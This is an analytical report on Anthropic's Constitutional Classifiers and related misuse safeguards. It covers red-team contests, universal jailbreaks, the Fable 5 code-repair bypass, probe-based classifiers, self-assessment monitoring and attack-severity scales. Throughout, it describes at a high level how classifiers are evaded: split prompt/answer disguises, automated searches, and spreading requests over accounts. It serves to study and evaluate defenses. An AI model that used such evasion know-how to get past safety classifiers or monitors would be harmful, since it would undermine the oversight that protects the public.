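The abstract's claim covers only an "early" system, the one that people attacked. That system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, and the paper reports different tests for that version.

| | Version people attacked | Version proposed for use |
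|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computation | High, no figure given | 23.7% |
| Main test | Over 3,000 estimated hours of human attacks | Automated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | 4.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |

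The 0.38 percentage point increase, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. The automated prompts included new techniques and some attacks designed to get around classifiers, but the prompts were fixed in advance.

The paper reports no large human test of the version with the low refusal rate. Because the abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% close together, a hurried reader could conclude that one system had achieved both.

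### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at a time. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom got past the first question. They spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced on February 9 that someone had passed every level but that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found". Four days later, Anthropic updated its web announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* to confirm that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak borderline because it needed changes between questions and the attacker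 had to supply parts of one answer. The four winners received $55,000 in total.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could patch them in a real product. But participants had only seven days, while a determined group could work for months.

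Anthropic's claim became more modest as the evidence changed. The original announcement warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. After the contest, the company wrote that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks", especially alongside other methods. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published with a second paper in January 2026, said that the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, but that one had been found.

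### A condition for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science background make weapons of mass destruction needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

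In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. The classifiers were central to these protections. At first they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In its release announcement, Anthropic said that the protections did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks and that it expected people to discover new ones.

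#### What "robust" came to mean

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company could not find a reliable number for how robust its safeguards should be. Anthropic therefore interpreted the requirement as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Of these paths, it worried most about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online and use for weeks.

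Anthropic's case that it had blocked this path rests on three claims:

- **Finding a universal jailbreak takes a lot of work.** The four winners of the February contest each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average.
- **Anthropic would probably learn of one.** It paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and used slower, more powerful classifiers to check conversations afterwards.
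- **Anthropic could fix it quickly.** A language model would write many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the company would train a new classifier on them.

Anthropic tested the third claim on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming. Training a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of the red-teaming period cut the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying a new classifier could take days. On one difficult test, the share of harmless biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The result is encouraging for attacks that resemble earlier ones, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that work in a new way, for which Anthropic allowed weeks or months.

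From these claims, Anthropic concluded that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The public version of the report gives no calculation for this estimate. The estimate shows how much the meaning of "robust" had changed, because a 60-day project could include 6 to 12 days on which the safeguard didn't work. Anthropic argued that interrupted access would not be enough for an amateur who needs constant guidance. The safeguards would help much less if such a person could get a complete plan in one afternoon, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection in that case.

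#### Evidence from earlier versions

The human tests again involved a different system. The contest classifiers dealt with chemical weapons and the first deployed ones with biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust.

Anthropic tested the classifiers it planned to release mostly with fixed attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had extracted harmful details during earlier red-teaming, compared with 93.1% for the older system. These tests show that the new classifiers recognized known attacks, but provide little evidence about how long a skilled person would need to find a new one.

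#### The jailbreak found before launch

Anthropic reported that its bounty program and other tests had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" before the release, and said it had a fix for each. It used one of these jailbreaks, developed by an expert red-teamer, in an experiment described in the report's appendix.

Twenty-four people with scientific training but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain a dangerous virus. One third had only the internet, another third also had a model without safeguards, and the remaining third used a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

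The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, within statistical error, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made Claude's answers much less useful, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

The experiment had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems also interrupted the jailbreak group's work, although Anthropic gave those participants an extra day and checked that the tool worked. The experiment is still more informative than a success rate because it measured whether the answers helped anyone.

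Anthropic's other evidence that jailbreaks reduce answer quality is mixed. In the February contest, successful answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions. But participants moved on as soon as they passed, so their jailbreaks might have been able to extract more.

### The second generation

Government testers continued to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several universal jailbreaks found by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the classifiers' scores and documents about the safeguards. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of just patching it.

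The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately. This worked only if the harm was recognizable in at least one of them alone. Attackers found ways to make each look harmless unless it was read with the other.

Such disguises can also make Claude's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the new system, tested two of them on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%. Because the loss varied between disguises, Anthropic expected attackers to find ones that reduced accuracy less.

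#### A cheap check on every conversation

Anthropic first replaced the input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but increased the classifiers' computation by half. To reduce the computation, the company had a smaller classifier screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

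The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, which directly reads Claude's internal representations, also called activations. If a_t is the full list of activations at token t, the probe's score is

z_t = w · a_t + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation, because Claude has already done the rest of the work. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

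During training, the system averages the scores of 16 neighboring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. There is another difficulty, because each training conversation has only one label, harmful or harmless. A harmful conversation may begin with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for recognizing them as innocent. Anthropic therefore gives each token a weight of

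e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄_s/τ) over all tokens s),

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ is a constant, set to 1. If a conversation had only two tokens, with scores of 4 and −2, the first would get 99.8% of the weight. The probe then learns mainly from the places where it is most confident of harm, and a confident false alarm costs it a lot.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

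#### Costs and test results

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the new system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which runs alongside the existing service and records what a safeguard would do. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated conversations.

The table compares four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

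| Design | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the version in the 2025 paper.

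The size of the drop in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the two-classifier design in the table refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that design is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. If the final design were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming that they occur independently, the chance of finding at most one would be

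e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A result this good could therefore be luck. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half the questions between tests, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

#### "No universal jailbreak yet"

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design, and Anthropic announced that none had "yet discovered a universal jailbreak". Unlike the 2025 claim, this one is about the system Anthropic meant to use, which has a low refusal rate. The word "yet" also makes clear that the result is provisional.

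However, the claim depends on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. A footnote in the paper defines one as a jailbreak that consistently works on "a majority of target queries", but the headline result counts only attacks that got answers to all eight queries. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to six or seven, which is a majority.

Another footnote shows that the results depended on who did the testing. No bounty participant had found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the previous design, which used a small classifier and a larger one. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report whether experts could do the same against the final design.

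The paper also revises the record of the first generation. After an average of 27 hours, testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every question from its version of the two-classifier design. Anthropic's announcement the same month mentioned only one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### Watching patterns across many requests

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard in its bounty program. UK AISI did not say whether it had tested the design that includes the probe, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the January claim.

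The method was far beyond most attackers' abilities. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The testers also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. UK AISI told both companies before publishing and withheld details of the method, and both companies developed specific countermeasures.

UK AISI's main advice was to watch for patterns across many requests. A classifier that judges each conversation separately treats an attacker's ten-thousandth attempt like the first. But an automated search produces many blocked requests. If a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests will trigger it less than once on average, so an account with hundreds of flags stands out. The company can then suspend the account before the search succeeds. An attacker could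 spread the work over many accounts, so the monitoring would also have to look for links between them.

This advice came as Anthropic was relying less on one of its own forms of monitoring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" the slower classifiers that check conversations afterwards, because it hadn't found them useful enough to prioritize. These classifiers had been one of the layers in the May 2025 argument, though they are not necessarily the kind of monitoring that UK AISI recommended.

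Other layers had become stronger. The maximum bounty had risen to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were testing the classifiers. Anthropic also said it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change, which addresses the earlier problem of testing one version and releasing another. It described its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

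The classifiers remain a condition for release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Coverage has not always been complete, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has also extended the approach to other dangers, launching Claude Fable 5 with cybersecurity classifiers.

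## Claude Fable 5 and the June 2026 suspension

Claude Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw it. Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass would help an attacker, and most of the evidence that could settle the question is private.

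### The launch claim

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend important software, while Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two versions differ only in their safeguards, so a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker roughly the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the world's strongest model for cybersecurity.

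The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In another test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This was a static evaluation, so it provides little evidence about new techniques. Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

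Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". A technique that unlocked only one kind of attack, or needed extra work for each new task, would not count. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic had not said whether testers found any partial jailbreaks.

Anthropic's June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a larger figure, "thousands of hours in total", including work by its own staff and by governments. It repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but left out UK AISI's progress towards one. The two statements are consistent, but the second is more reassuring.

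### What Amazon found

The only detailed outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with deliberately planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so the repairs revealed where the flaws were. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

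Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then, the company had given the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

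This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report would have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do, because less capable models can find the same flaws. To find out whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can, one would need to test it on much harder flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but described no such test.

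Neither company has published the report, so outsiders can't check how many attempts the researchers made or how often they succeeded.

### The government's case

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes sources who said Jassy had first mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Politico's different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

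The next day, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

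Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The letter's contents became known when Bloomberg obtained a copy. The fullest account from a named government figure is a social media post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly".

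A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The source said that officials told the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without explaining the problem, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

News reports also differ about how much the bypass exposed. Fox Business reported that it opened the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Amazon had reached only "portions" of Mythos. A later Axios report, *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), quotes an official saying the government had run its own tests, but the results are not public.

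The government may have had other reasons to act. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are correct, the government's response is a poor guide to how severe the jailbreak was.

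### What outside experts said

Moussouris argued that Amazon had used Fable 5 to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, as software defenders do every day. She did not consider this a bypass, and predicted that trying to block it would make the model worse at defense.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they pointed out that several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could review code in a similar way. Moussouris, one of the signatories, acknowledged that the others hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

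The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This claim weakened the government's reasoning but also contradicted Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Sacks accepted Anthropic's warnings about the model and argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

### The safety margin

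Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had reached only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and harmful requests score at least 70 unless disguised. If the classifier blocks only requests that score 70 or more, an attacker who disguises a harmful request so that it scores 65 will get an answer. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops that attack but also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 69, which are the safety margin.

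A jailbreak that lowers every score by 30 points would now get a request past the classifier by reducing its score from 60 to 30. But the classifier would still block a harmful request whose score fell from 90 to 60. Anthropic argued that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor in this sense.

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. The table gives a few of its examples.

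| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

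Most of what Amazon reported fits the two lower-risk categories, but the exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic called the episode routine defensive work, but it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits". By that standard, the exploit seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even though weaker models could have produced it.

The list came out after the suspension. Anthropic had said at launch that it tuned the classifiers cautiously, but outsiders could not have used that statement to tell an expected failure from a serious one. A developer that defines the margin only after a bypass can claim to have planned for almost any minor failure. Now that the list is public, outsiders can judge the next bypass against it.

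Classifiers also have difficulty separating low-risk from high-risk work, because the distinction depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, and a user's request may not reveal that. Two people can submit different programs with the same instruction, and only one program may contain a flaw that requires Mythos-level skill to find.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the bypass. But according to the official quoted by Axios, the NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made further fixes. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

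Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". It did not say how many cases it tested or how much they varied. The figure does not cover other techniques, including any that someone might design after studying the new classifier.

The 99% block rate is also weak evidence of how much harm the change prevented. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The user may still get much the same result unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also stop the request. This fallback is consistent with Anthropic's aim of keeping Mythos-level abilities from attackers, but blocking 99% of these requests does not prevent 99% of the output that worried the government.

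#### False positives

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. At launch, the company reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It did not update that figure when Fable 5 returned.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this downside. She argued that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they will have to defend themselves with a weaker model whenever the classifier makes a mistake.

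Her two arguments partly conflict. When opposing the export controls, she said weaker models can find the same flaws as Fable 5. If so, defenders lose little on those flaws when Opus 4.8 takes over. They lose more on difficult flaws, where Fable 5 is better. Measuring this loss would require comparing how well both models complete the harmless tasks that the classifier now blocks.

#### CAISI's verdict

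Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's report of this verdict is public, not the tests behind it. The verdict is more favorable than the official's account, in which CAISI had rejected the first changes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be much stronger than those of other models and still fail against one simple technique.

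### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
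- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the four scores determines a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example when a developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

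Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe because the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak produced the same output today, it would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

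Rating jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for estimating harm, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only reproduces what a free scanner does. But if a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, many jailbreaks of Claude become less severe by this measure. A company could then report fewer serious jailbreaks than last year without having improved its classifiers, so ratings from different dates don't show whether a defense has improved.

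The rating of the bypass that Amazon found depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. The bypass was easy to discover, which would normally raise its score. But if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. If officials are right that it gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5, it could rate far higher. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed to test the technique on harder flaws to find out who was right.

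The draft does not name an independent body to do the scoring. Researchers send suspected jailbreaks to Anthropic through a reporting program, and the company proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. A developer would therefore rate failures of its own product, and a low rating would save it work and embarrassment. The rule against lowering a rating gives some protection, but the developer could still initially score the four axes low.

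Anthropic also promised to share significant jailbreaks and new safeguards with the government, which could test them independently and so check the company's ratings. Outsiders would benefit only if the government published its results.

### Later jailbreak claims and the November pause

Besides Amazon, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5, posting what appeared to be harmful answers about cybersecurity and chemistry soon after the launch. Anthropic disputed that these showed a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Pliny's claim remains unconfirmed. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

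Anthropic worded its claim differently for the next version, Fable 5.1, writing in the system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" has the same meaning as on the CJS scale, this claim covers only the top level, and there could still be jailbreaks rated high. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI, which had made progress against Fable 5, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

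Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9. The two are one model, and the public version has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

Three weeks later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, the company had called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" of Fable 5. The two positions are compatible because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage, so a filter that is good enough for one model may not be for the next.

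## What deployed systems use and what outside testers find

The dispute over Fable 5 was about a single classifier, but companies also use several other safeguards to protect a deployed model. In July 2026, outside testers compared how well different companies' models were protected. They found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading model, but estimated that finding one for Google's or SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) would cost less than $300. Such tests cover only the services that testers can reach. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

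### The layers around a model

The table lists the main layers that Anthropic uses against misuse, and where each idea comes from.

| Layer | How Anthropic uses it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Claude learns to decline harmful requests | Published research |
| Classifiers | Automated checks block help with weapons or cyberattacks | Published research, including Anthropic's own |
| Account monitoring | Staff review suspicious activity and ban accounts | Ordinary security practice |
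| Vetted access | Approved organizations can use Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable | Ordinary security practice |
| Fallback | A weaker model answers requests that the classifiers divert from Fable | Ordinary engineering practice |
| Bounties | Outsiders earn money for reporting jailbreaks | Ordinary security practice |

Only refusal training and classifiers resemble the defenses that researchers publish and break. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, closely resembles the internal check that Zou and colleagues tried alongside circuit breakers. The other layers make it riskier to look for a jailbreak, reduce what an attacker gains from one, or help the company hear about it sooner. An attack success rate doesn't measure these effects, because they don't make a jailbreak less likely to work.

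Companies publish some figures for these layers, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it is little help in judging weapons-related misuse. In September 2026 the company announced that it had blocked several malicious uses of its models, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Such cases show that monitoring catches some attackers, but not what share.

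In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated jailbreak finder at least as good as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October, after Anthropic compared the tool with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September and judged the results itself. An automated attacker can test every new version of a classifier, which would help with the problem of testing one version and releasing another.

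OpenAI uses at least refusal training and classifiers. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with these layers on and off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Outside tests reveal less about Google's and SpaceXAI's defenses. Both companies' models refuse nearly all plainly worded requests for help with chemical weapons or explosives, but a tester who sees only a refusal can't always tell whether training or a filter produced it.

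Industry summaries don't show which safeguards each company has deployed. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes measures that its members were "employing or researching" without separating the two. Membership in the Forum is therefore no evidence that a company uses any particular safeguard.

### Self-assessment

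A classifier that reads a whole conversation takes a lot of compute because it repeats work the main model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a method that uses less compute, in which Claude judges the conversation it has just had. One of the researchers is Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the defenses described in earlier sections.

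The method has three steps:

1. After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking it to assess the conversation's safety.
2. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason.
3. Each night, the system groups the flags by customer, and Anthropic's safety team looks at customers with several high-priority flags in one day.

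The detail about nightly grouping comes from a Chinese news account of the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), which also reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude. The increase is small because Claude's calculations for the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few more words.

Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote sample assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude trained only on the assessments, so that it didn't learn to produce the harmful conversations that came before them. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for correct categories and for priority scores close to the stronger model's.

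#### What 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

These figures measure agreement with another AI system, because nobody knows which conversations were harmful. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier found 800 of them. Self-assessment would have caught 78% of those, or 624. It might have caught all or none of the other 200, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The low end is plausible because Claude learned the task from another Claude model and may miss the same conversations.

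If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% would make about 93% of flags wrong, because a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy many users, so it makes more sense to use the flags to decide which customers a person should review.

#### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block answers

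When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, which explains that attackers can see when a filter blocks them and rephrase the request until it passes. Another possible reason for the small drop is that a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer may also lead it to classify the request as harmless.

Running the check silently denies attackers feedback, because a user whom Claude flags doesn't find out until Anthropic acts. By then the attacker already has the answer, so silent monitoring works best against long projects, such as building a weapon, and does little to stop someone who needs only one answer.

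Self-assessment seems to have been more useful than the slower classifiers that Anthropic de-emphasized in February 2026. It has been running since June and has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, Anthropic used it to trace more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer, and reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it exposed a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

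More capable models are much better at detecting violations. In a comparison of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Claude also recognized kinds of misuse that researchers had left out of its training. For instance, it still caught at least 80% of fraud after they removed every example of fraud.

The method depends on linking requests, which is a problem for business customers who don't let Anthropic keep their data. In November 2026 the company began a public test of a version for these customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this version looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

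### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Companies usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own earlier models, which doesn't show how the safeguards compare with a competitor's. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks against models from four companies. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

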